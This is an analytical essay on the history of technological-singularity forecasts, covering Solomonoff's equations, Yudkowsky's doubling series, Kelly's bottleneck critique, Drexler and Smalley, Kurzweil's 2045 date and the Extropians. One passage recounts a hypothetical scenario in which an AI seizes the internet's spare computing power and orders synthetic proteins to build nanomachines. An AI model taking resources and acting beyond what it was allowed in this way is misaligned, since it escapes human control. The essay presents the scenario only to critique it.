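An engineer who set out to make a cheaper battery might do most of the work without touching one. Physicists already know the laws that govern the atoms and electrons inside it, so a computer could in principle work out how a new chemistry would behave before anyone mixed it. Several writers have built a picture of the singularity on this possibility. The reasoning goes like this:

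1. Known physical laws determine how ordinary materials and machines behave.
2. A mind that knows the laws and has enough computing power can test a design in simulation instead of in a workshop.
3. If that mind works much faster than people do, it will finish in a few years designs that human engineers would have reached only after decades.
4. Some of the designs are for faster computers. These speed the mind up, so each new batch of designs comes from further in the future.

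The mind in this picture must be faster than a good human engineer, but it needn't be cleverer. People would experience the singularity as technology arriving early. Vinge expected something similar in 1993, when he wrote that developments people had thought might come in "a million years", if ever, would probably happen in the next century.

### Growing theories and designing ahead

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote *Summa Technologiae* in 1963 and published it in 1964. The English translation came out in 2013, according to Lem.pl's *Summa technologiae*. Lem compared the evolution of technology with that of living things, and he proposed using evolution to advance science. The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing*, a review of the book, describes his method of "information farming". "Information should develop from information," Lem wrote, "just as organisms develop from organisms."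 The genes of microorganisms would stand for theories, and people would breed new discoveries by controlling how the organisms evolved.

Evolution works because the environment kills badly adapted organisms. A farm for theories also needs a way to remove bad theories, and the obvious one is to compare them with measurements. Without this check, the farm would breed theories that are good at passing whatever test the farmer set. Every later version of the idea has to deal with the same problem.

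K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, gave the idea a more practical form in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book is mainly about assemblers, hypothetical machines far smaller than a cell that would build things by placing molecules precisely. Drexler expected computers to take over engineering too, turning a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help. He called this automated engineering. He also described design-ahead, in which engineers use known principles to design things that nobody yet has the tools to build, so that the designs are ready when the tools arrive.

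Drexler's case depends on a distinction between science and engineering. Nobody can say in advance what new law of nature a physicist will discover, but an engineer who stays within known laws can work out what a future machine would do. For example, in 1903, 54 years before the first satellite flew, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations for a rocket that would burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen and could leave the Earth. His calculations showed that such a rocket was possible, but they were far from a full set of plans, and many engines exploded as later engineers worked out the rest.

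Drexler also estimated that assemblers could build hardware that would do what a brain does, but about a million times faster. Vinge later used the same speedup to illustrate weak superhumanity.

Other people later tried design-ahead on Drexler's own machines. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) assumes a tiny fabricator, which nobody had built, and works out how to combine many of them into a factory that could copy itself. It covers the power supply, radiation damage and the joints between parts. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle respond to the complaint that such designs are useless until someone can build them, arguing that people can't judge how hard a thing is to build until they have a design for it. That seems right, but they also concede that nobody had produced a complete design for an assembler, the best-known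 candidate for design-ahead, and that one would take a coordinated team some years.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the feedback between computers and their designers into equations. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, started from a machine that solves problems in science and mathematics about as well as a person. Training the first one might cost a great deal, but copying its memory into a second would cost very little. Within about ten years, he thought, people could build ten thousand of them, enough to match the whole community of creative computer scientists. Two equations describe what happens next:

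dC/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173C

C is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machines. In the first equation, the community grows each year by the computing power that the year's spending buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose 0.173 as the constant so that the price of computing halves every four years when C is 1, which was roughly the pace in 1985. If C doubles, the price halves every two years.

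Together the equations give:

dC/dt = 0.087(C² − 1) + R

When C is large, the squared term dominates and growth is hyperbolic with an exponent of 2, like von Foerster's population. C reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. If a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the entire human community (R = 1), this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting spending by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

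Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million by 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year, they would reach what he called the "infinity point" 11 years later, around 2036. This assumes that researchers have worked out how to make the machines intelligent by then. He thought the general theory of problem solving they needed could take from one to fifty years to develop.

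Like Ord, he didn't expect a literal infinity, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. To illustrate this, he listed the inventions and discoveries of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear power, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine them all appearing in a single year.

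With R = 0.1 in Solomonoff's equation, the community takes more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold. It then grows from ten times its original size to a hundred times in about one year, during which computing has to become a hundred times cheaper. At the old pace, that would have taken about 27 years. The equations have no term for building a chip factory or testing its chips. Solomonoff knew that the price of computing had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and he admitted that for technologies not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

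In an afterthought, however, he suggested that a machine a hundred times as large might do much more than a hundred times the work. Two scientists who communicate well produce far more than two who work separately, and the parts of one large machine could share their thoughts in full detail.

### Two years, one year, six months

In 1996 Yudkowsky, then still a teenager, gave a much shorter version in an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". A blog post from 2005, *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, quotes the opening. Computing speed doubles every two years. If AIs do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on:

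2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

The speed becomes infinite after four years, by the same arithmetic as the bouncing ball. The version quoted in 2005 gave 2021 as the date.

The AIs in the series get faster but not more intelligent, and each doubling takes two years from their own point of view. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter later compared how such a process looks from inside and outside.

The series holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling takes 50 percent more research than the last, the calendar times are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling still takes two years and there is no singular date. The series also holds only if nothing except thinking takes time. If every new generation of chips has to spend six months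 in a factory, no doubling can take less than six months, and the speed is finite on every date.

### How far ahead the designs would come

The following calculation of a design lead is only an illustration, and none of these writers made it. If machines do research at s times the human speed, they do s years' worth in one calendar year. People alone would have done one year's worth, so the lead grows by s − 1 years. Over T years, the lead is the integral of (s − 1), which is the sum of those yearly gains as s changes.

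The table compares a constant speed of 10 with a speed that starts at 2 and doubles every year.

| Calendar year | Lead at a constant speed of 10 (years) | Rising speed | Lead at the rising speed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 27 | 16 | 17 |
| 4 | 36 | 32 | 39 |
| 5 | 45 | 64 | 84 |

At the constant speed, the lead grows by nine years every year, so after five years, designs appear that people would have reached 45 years later. When the speed increases, the lead is smaller for the first three years, but by the end of the fifth it is growing by 63 years per year. Someone who watched only the first two years would probably call the progress good but not astonishing.

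The rising speed in this example is an ordinary exponential, so an enormous design lead doesn't require a finite-time singularity.

The lead is a rough measure, because human progress doesn't run at a steady pace or in a fixed order. A machine that had done 84 years' worth of research wouldn't have come up with the same inventions that people would have after 84 years. It would also have only designs, which somebody would still have to build.

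### Experiments that take their own time

Both columns assume that every part of research speeds up together. Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for Wired, attacked that assumption in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He asked what would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared, and answered "not much".

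Kelly was replying to a scenario from the Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky helped to found. In the scenario, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and in a few hours learns to design artificial proteins. It orders some by email, and two days later it has the parts of a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones. Kelly objected that no mind could discover how the human body works by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough data. Someone would have to do more experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Kelly allowed that simulations can run fast, but he said people have to check them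 against the real thing, which can't be sped up in the same way.

AI programs have since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins. This somewhat supports the scenario, but the programs learned from a huge archive of shapes that laboratories had measured over decades, which supports Kelly's argument.

A simple formula shows how much a bottleneck matters. Suppose a project takes people 100 weeks, of which they spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. If a machine does all the thinking instantly, the 20 weeks of waiting are left, and the project is five times as fast. In general, if a share f of the work can't be sped up and the rest goes s times faster, then

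total speed-up = 1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

However large s becomes, the result stays below 1/f. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If 5% of research can't be sped up, the overall speedup is limited to 20 times, and if 20% can't, it is limited to 5 times.

Applying the formula to the two examples above changes the design lead a lot:

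| Share that can't be sped up | Highest possible speed-up | Lead after 5 years, thinking 10 times faster | Lead after 5 years, speed of thought doubling yearly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 45 years | 84 years |
| 5% | 20 | 29 years | 35 years |
| 20% | 5 | 13 years | 13 years |

If 20% of the work still runs at the old pace, the machine whose thinking reaches 64 times human speed does no better over the five years than the one that stays at 10. The slow share also limits much faster machines. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, refers to their argument that AIs could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. Even at that speed, research would go just under 20 times faster if 5% of the work still ran at the old pace. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AIs would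 have to spend some time on physical tests.

In an online debate about Vinge's ideas, collected as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one participant objected that computers had become vastly faster over the century without much effect on the rate of progress. Another replied that there was presumably a threshold below which simulation tools make little difference. The formula shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose calculation is a tenth of research and computers take over only that part. Even infinitely fast computers would then make research only about 11% faster. If they take over nine tenths of the work, research can go 10 times faster, and if they take over 99%, 100 times. So a long period with little effect is weak evidence about what happens once machines do nearly everything.

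Kelly disagrees with the people he criticized mostly about the size of f, the share of research that faster thinking can't speed up. He suggested that thinking may be only a small part of science. If thinking is a fifth of research, then f is 80% and research can never go more than 1.25 times faster. But he also hoped that a superhuman AI would speed up discovery significantly, which requires a smaller f. His argument is strong against the claim that discoveries could arrive in a day, but weaker against the claim that a century of progress could happen in ten years, which is possible with an f just under 10%.

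The share also varies between fields. Mathematicians need almost no experiments, while testing whether a drug adds twenty years to human life takes a long time. (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later listed such limits.) So we should expect design leads to be very uneven, perhaps a century in some parts of mathematics and a few years in medicine.

### Fewer experiments, or more at once

The share f depends on how researchers work, and running experiments in parallel can reduce it. Suppose a battery maker has a thousand candidate materials and each takes a month to test. Testing them one at a time would take 83 years, but testing them all at once would take a month, if the company can pay for a thousand sets of equipment. Parallel testing doesn't shorten any single test, and it doesn't help when the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the last. So f depends on the time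 taken by the longest chain of experiments that must be done in sequence, which can be much less than the total time spent in laboratories.

Another way is to learn more from each experiment. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story written to make this point. It takes place in a world where people as clever as Einstein are common. One day the stars begin to change in brightness, one star per second, and the pattern turns out to be a picture sent from another universe. The picture contains about four million bits, and the next one arrives ten years later. By the third picture, physicists have a nearly correct theory of the senders' physics. The senders are slow and not very bright. People eventually persuade them to give access to their internet, work out the senders' equivalent of protein folding, do "simulated engineering in their simulated physics" and send orders to the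 senders' laboratories. The time from the first conversation to the first nanomachine is three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. One extra bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Even within that limit, ten bits could narrow a thousand equally likely theories down to about one. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

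A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The gravitational pull between two apples is billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze, so no webcam could detect it. The video shows only that things fall, which would also happen if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a heavy lead ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, a setup nobody would arrive at by accident. More frames would add little, since the two-thousandth frame of a falling apple contains almost no new information. The essay shows readers pictures of an apple and some grass, and titotal later reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

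I think titotal is right that data have to be of the right kind. But Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the one titotal mainly attacks, because considering a hypothesis is not the same as believing it. The people in Yudkowsky's story also rely on experiments, since they read the senders' physics papers and use the senders' laboratories. And titotal agrees that an AI with the same information as human physicists could have found the laws far faster than they did. So better theory can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but it can't eliminate them.

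A machine that designs batteries would start with everything in the textbooks, not with a webcam. The hard part would be working out what the known laws imply. One reader of titotal's essay points out that this can be much harder than writing the laws down. The theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together can be written as a short equation, but nobody knows how to solve it numerically in every case.

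### What it costs to simulate matter

The same trouble arises with ordinary materials. Quantum mechanics describes electrons with a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. If a computer records positions crudely, with ten points in each of the three directions of space, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and two electrons have a million possible arrangements. A water molecule has ten electrons, which gives 10^30 arrangements, far more than all the world's computers could store. A single atom of cobalt, a metal used in many batteries, has 27 electrons, which gives 10^81 arrangements, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

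The electrons can't be treated separately because they repel one another, so the best place for each depends on where the others are. Every extra electron multiplies the work by a thousand, so a computer a thousand times more powerful can handle just one more. Chemists have exact methods that are much more efficient than this grid, but the work they require also grows steeply. A large quantum computer might avoid the problem in some cases.

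In practice, scientists and engineers leave out detail that they hope won't matter:

- Density functional theory keeps track of how densely electrons fill each point in space instead of listing every arrangement. In standard versions, doubling the number of electrons makes the calculation about eight times longer. Nobody knows the exact form of one term in the equations, so chemists approximate it. The usual approximations badly underestimate the band gap of many semiconductors, a property that matters for any electronic device.
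- Molecular dynamics treats atoms roughly as balls joined by springs. It moves them forward in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so a thousandth of a second takes around a trillion steps. The simplest versions can't show a chemical bond breaking.
- Finite-element analysis ignores atoms altogether. An engineer divides a bridge or a wing into small blocks, gives each block the measured stiffness of the material, and calculates how they push on one another.

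Kelly is right that these methods rely on measurements, either as inputs or to check the results. But one measurement can serve many designs. Once a laboratory has measured the strength of a type of steel, engineers can use the figure for thousands of bridges without building a trial version of each.

Other systems are hard to simulate because small errors grow. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala considers the argument that complexity and noise increase exponentially the further ahead one predicts, so even a superhuman mind might have only a limited advantage. He replies that the existence of a limit doesn't mean humans are anywhere near it. Engineers also have an advantage over forecasters, because they can choose what to build. An architect can design a roof that will survive almost any weather next month, even though nobody can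 predict what that weather will be.

### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler took the same approach to assemblers. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that followed *Engines of Creation*, he favoured stiff, diamond-like parts and left wide safety margins, so that approximate calculations would be good enough.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in a 2001 Scientific American article that no such machine could work. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once, and its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers that hold individual atoms. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, where they would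 react through ordinary chemistry. He pointed out that cells already contain molecular machines that build things, such as the ribosomes that make proteins.

Drexler and Smalley exchanged letters in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but wrote that these work in water and so can't make materials like steel or silicon crystals. He also argued that pushing two molecules together without something like an enzyme or a ribosome would rarely produce the reaction you want. Drexler replied that machines in general don't need water, even though biology does.

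Smalley's objection covered whole classes of reaction, so neither one faulty design nor one good simulation would have settled the matter. Supporters of assemblers relied on the number of alternatives. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that nobody can be sure a particular solution will work, but when every problem has many possible solutions, at least one almost certainly will. If ten independent solutions each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 97%. But if all ten depend on the same kind of reaction, or on the same approximation in the software, they could all fail together.

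In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that people could do the theoretical calculations but could not yet reliably predict how fast such manufacturing systems would run, how many errors they would make or which reactions they could perform. The committee recommended research that would lead to experimental demonstrations.

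## Kurzweil's exponential curves and the date 2045, 1999 to 2024

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognizing speech, predicted when the machines that Drexler and Smalley argued about would arrive. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025 and machines that think as well as people in 2029. He got such dates by extending curves of past progress. He accepted that machines would redesign themselves ever faster, but he saw this as the continuation of an acceleration that began with life.

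### One curve made of many

Kurzweil introduced his "law of accelerating returns" in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) explains it at length. He argues that each stage of evolution produces better tools for the next, so the process speeds up. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with people doing what mutation and selection did before.

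Any single technology follows an S-curve. Kurzweil claims that when one curve flattens, another technology takes over, and that a line drawn over the top of all the S-curves keeps rising exponentially. His main example is computing, which has gone from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, they moved to transistors. For 49 machines, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips.

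If each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and arrives ten years later, the line drawn over the tops of their curves stays exponential, rising tenfold per decade. If the ceilings rise by smaller and smaller factors, or the replacements come late, the line flattens. In computing, a replacement had arrived in time on four occasions, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil expected more because better computers help engineers design the next ones. He thought the physical limits of matter and energy wouldn't matter for a couple of centuries.

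Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a mathematical version. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

These two equations make W grow exponentially. To get a doubling time that shrinks, as in his data, Kurzweil adds N, the resources devoted to computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially as well:

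dW/dt = c₂NV

In Kurzweil's model, world knowledge (W) grows as a double exponential, so it stays finite. He also considers a hyperbolic equation, in which W reaches infinity in finite time, but rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. His singularity is therefore "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth" rather than a finite-time singularity, and he concedes that the curve has no mathematical break.

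The extra acceleration comes entirely from N, the spending on computing. Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, and if it levelled off, W would return to ordinary exponential growth. The later data look more like an ordinary exponential. A profile in the NZ Herald describes Kurzweil's graph of the computing power a dollar could buy over 85 years as a steadily rising diagonal line. If the vertical axis was logarithmic, as it usually is in his charts, that line means a constant doubling time.

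### A billion times all human brainpower

Kurzweil has described the singularity as "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He set the date at 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

The billion comes from a short calculation:

1. Simulating what one human brain does takes about 10^16 calculations per second.
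2. Ten billion brains, a rounded-up figure for humanity, make 10^26.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second.
4. The world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.

The book's own formula for computing power doesn't quite match step 3. It reaches 10^26 in 2049 and gives about 2.4 × 10^24 for 2045, which would make that year's machines about 24 million times as powerful as all human brains, not a billion times. It is hard to see how the difference would matter to anyone alive then, which makes the date seem arbitrary. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by a project that studies AI forecasts, asks why a factor of a billion should mark the event at all. Kurzweil expected machines to overtake all human brainpower in the early 2030s, which would surely be disruptive already. He answered in the book that this wouldn't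 yet expand our own intelligence profoundly.

Kurzweil has kept the date 2045 but changed what he predicts for it. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him describing the singularity as the point when people will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. According to the publisher's summary of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), people will connect their brains to AI by 2045 and become a million times more intelligent. Multiplying a person's intelligence by a million is a far smaller change than building machines a billion times more powerful than all people combined.

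Because Kurzweil expected humans to merge with machines, he was willing, unlike Vinge, to describe life after the Singularity. He thought the new intelligence would grow out of human civilization and that people could already say meaningful things about it.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast has run late. By his formula, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing, 10^16 calculations per second, in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in late 2022 for about $1,600, does about 8 × 10^13 standard calculations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly a two-hundredth of what he predicted. With the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use, the shortfall is perhaps 25-fold. Kurzweil had argued that errors of this size hardly matter, because computing power that doubles every year makes up a factor of 100 in about six years. If it doubles every two years, making up that factor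 takes 13 years.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, or grows about 7% a year.

His figure comes out if every decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times, and the tenth at 1,024 times:

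10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This overstates the total, because the rate is lower for most of each decade. If it rises continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

∫ 2^(t/10) dt from 0 to 100 = (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

| Period | Counted at closing rates | Continuous growth | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 2000 | 20 years | 14 years | 25 years in 2001, 20 in 2006 |
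| 2000 to 2025 | 100 years | 67 years | 100 years |
| 2000 to 2100 | 20,460 years | 14,800 years | 20,000 years |

Both 14,800 and 20,460 assume that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that assumption matters more than the difference between them. If the rate had always doubled every decade, everything people achieved before 1900 would amount to about five days of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil avoids this absurd result by holding that the doubling time was longer in the past and is still shrinking. On that view, the twenty-first century should bring more than 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, so the figure doesn't follow from his full theory either.

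A bigger problem is that nobody has defined a "year of progress". The highest national life expectancy has risen fairly steadily for well over a century, by about two and a half years per decade. By that measure, a century brings about 100 years of progress, whereas computing power per dollar, if it doubles every year, grows by a factor of 2^100 in a century. Kurzweil counts "paradigm shifts", fundamental changes of method, but he gives no rule for identifying one or for deciding whether the web is a bigger shift than the telephone.

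By Kurzweil's count, the 25 years after 2001 should have brought a century of progress at the 2001 rate, or four times as much as the whole twentieth century. One could argue that this happened in computing, but it seems very doubtful in daily life, since the twentieth century brought antibiotics, air travel and electricity in most homes. Without a unit of progress, the question can't be settled. Kurzweil did give one concrete example. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating machines built by nanotechnology were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they needed a century of progress at the rate of the time, and concluded that they would take 25 calendar years. Nobody has built such a machine of the kind that Drexler described.

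### The milestone chart

In the 2006 article, Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth becomes explosive beyond "the knee of the curve". Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, and Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected that an exponential has no knee. They are right mathematically, because the apparent bend moves whenever the graph's scale changes. Kurzweil can still say that people think and learn at a fairly fixed speed, so change may at some point become too fast for them to follow. That point would depend on human limits, and he would need some way to measure it.

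Critics also objected that Kurzweil mistakes S-curves for exponentials. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, so the dispute is about the overall trend across successive technologies. Modis fitted an S-curve to major events in the history of the universe and estimated that the rate of change was already near its peak around 1990. Because an S-curve and an exponential look alike early on, the choice between them depends heavily on the most recent events.

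Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of such events, from the first life through writing and printing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

Kevin Kelly, the critic of "thinkism", pointed out that a chart built this way points to "now" whenever someone draws it. Suppose each gap is half the age of the event that begins it. An event a million years ago is followed by one half a million years ago, then one a quarter of a million years ago, and the series converges on the present. Someone who drew the chart in 1900, using the events that seemed important then, would have found that they converged on 1900. People also know more about recent events and tend to divide them more finely.

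The chart also can't show whether a singularity would fall in 2000 or 2045. An event 10,000 years before 2000 is 10,045 years before 2045, a difference of less than half a percent. Only the last few points could separate the two dates, and those depend most on what the person drawing the chart considers important.

The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had picked his events to fit the trend. The chart does count the telephone, electricity and radio as one milestone, but the computer and the personal computer as two. Kurzweil had already addressed this kind of criticism in the 2005 book by plotting 15 lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and he got much the same slope.

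The lists show that Kurzweil didn't invent the pattern, but they are less independent than they look. According to his notes, Modis collected 13 of them, with 203 events in all, and supplied the exact dates for several. Three cover only the evolution of humans and their close relatives, which adds recent events. The 15 authors could also share a bias towards their own times.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, counted innovations differently and got the opposite result. In 2005 he reported that important innovations per head of world population had peaked in 1873 and that American patents per head had peaked in 1915. Kurzweil called Huebner's list of events arbitrary, but the same complaint applies to Kurzweil's own lists. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per head could have fallen by three quarters without any drop in the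 total. If everyone can use an invention once it exists, the total seems the better measure of progress. Huebner's figures fit better with the idea that each new invention takes more people than the last than with a decline in progress.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they started from the premise that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create an equivalent from scratch.

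Allen and Greaves thought understanding of the brain would come too slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake". *The Pace Of Progress* (The Dish, 2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Each discovery reveals more variation to explain, so each further step takes more effort. Progress would continue, but the added effort could cancel the gains from better scanners and faster computers.

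In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, which already dealt with the brain's complexity. In the book, Kurzweil argues that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, most of them repetitive, and he estimated that it could be compressed to 30 to 100 million. The cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, has more than half of the brain's neurons but only a few types of cell, wired in a pattern that repeats billions of times. Researchers in Texas had simulated 10,000 of its neurons and reproduced a simple kind of learning, in which people learn to blink at a tone that often precedes a puff of air.

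That argument counters the view that the brain has a separate design for every connection. It doesn't show that scientists will understand the brain soon, because a short description can have consequences that are very hard to work out, as with the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly objected that Kurzweil confuses collecting data with gaining insight. Sequencing genomes had become exponentially cheaper, while understanding of genetics advanced slowly.

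The companies that built today's AI mostly avoided this problem by training large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text without first working out how the brain works. This approach is closest to the third of Allen's routes. The complexity brake may therefore be real but have had little effect on AI. Kurzweil didn't foresee this clearly either, since he called copying the brain's design "the most compelling scenario", but in 2001 he did mention training neural networks and having computers read all of the world's literature.

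### The 2029 date in 2026

Kurzweil has stood by his 2029 prediction for more than twenty years. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by then, meaning that judges who question it can't reliably tell it from a person. The bet calls for two-hour interviews. When *The Singularity Is Nearer* came out, he told the Guardian that 2029 was still right for both human-level intelligence and artificial general intelligence, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*.

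In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second has harder requirements, which include passing a long Turing test and having a robot assemble a model car. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, falls between the two.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of a panel of experts would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming it happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050, and the median among people with strong forecasting records was 2047. The institute has also warned that its experts seem to be underestimating progress,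 but 2029 still looks early for AI that meets this definition. A machine could win Kurzweil's bet without meeting it.

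## The communities that adopted the word and the split into schools, 1988 to 2013

Kurzweil's 2005 book did more than any other to popularize the singularity, but other people had been using the word for well over a decade by then. Novelists built plots around the idea, and a movement called the Extropians made it part of their programme for self-improvement. The Singularity Institute warned that a singularity could be dangerous, and Singularity University later sold courses under the name.

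### Novelists and Extropians

Science-fiction writers mainly saw the singularity as a plot problem, which Vinge dealt with in *Marooned in Realtime* by having his characters miss the event. Others found the idea funny, and Ken MacLeod called it "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven.

The Extropians took the singularity more seriously. Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1990 and its email list opened in 1991, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described a subculture with its own T-shirts, handshake and greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), whose members gave themselves hopeful new names. More was born Max O'Connor, and Mark Potts went by Mark Plus.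 In 1991 Potts coined "Singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity.

The Extropian programme had five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Its followers hoped to become "posthuman", with far greater mental and physical abilities. They expected accelerating technology to make this possible, so they had a practical interest in when that would happen.

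*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, a collection of answers by More and other Extropians, describes the singularity as the time when technology advances fastest. Progress speeds up because population and invention reinforce each other, but it must slow down near fundamental limits such as the speed of light. The rate of progress peaks only once, somewhere in between. If progress follows the standard S-curve, the peak is the midpoint, and half of all progress comes after it.

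The same FAQ distinguishes this peak from Vinge's horizon, which would presumably keep moving forward, so that nobody would reach it. It also gives 2035 as the most common guess for the singularity's near edge, with a calculation from 1998. A brain handles about 10^17 bits a second, and the hundred PCs you could buy for the cost of hiring one engineer handled about 2 × 10^12, so the brain was 50,000 times faster. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, computers match the brain in just over 31 years, around 2030. But the figure for the brain assumes that every connection works at its peak rate of a thousand signals a second. If the typical rate is a hundred times lower, computers match the brain about 13 years sooner.

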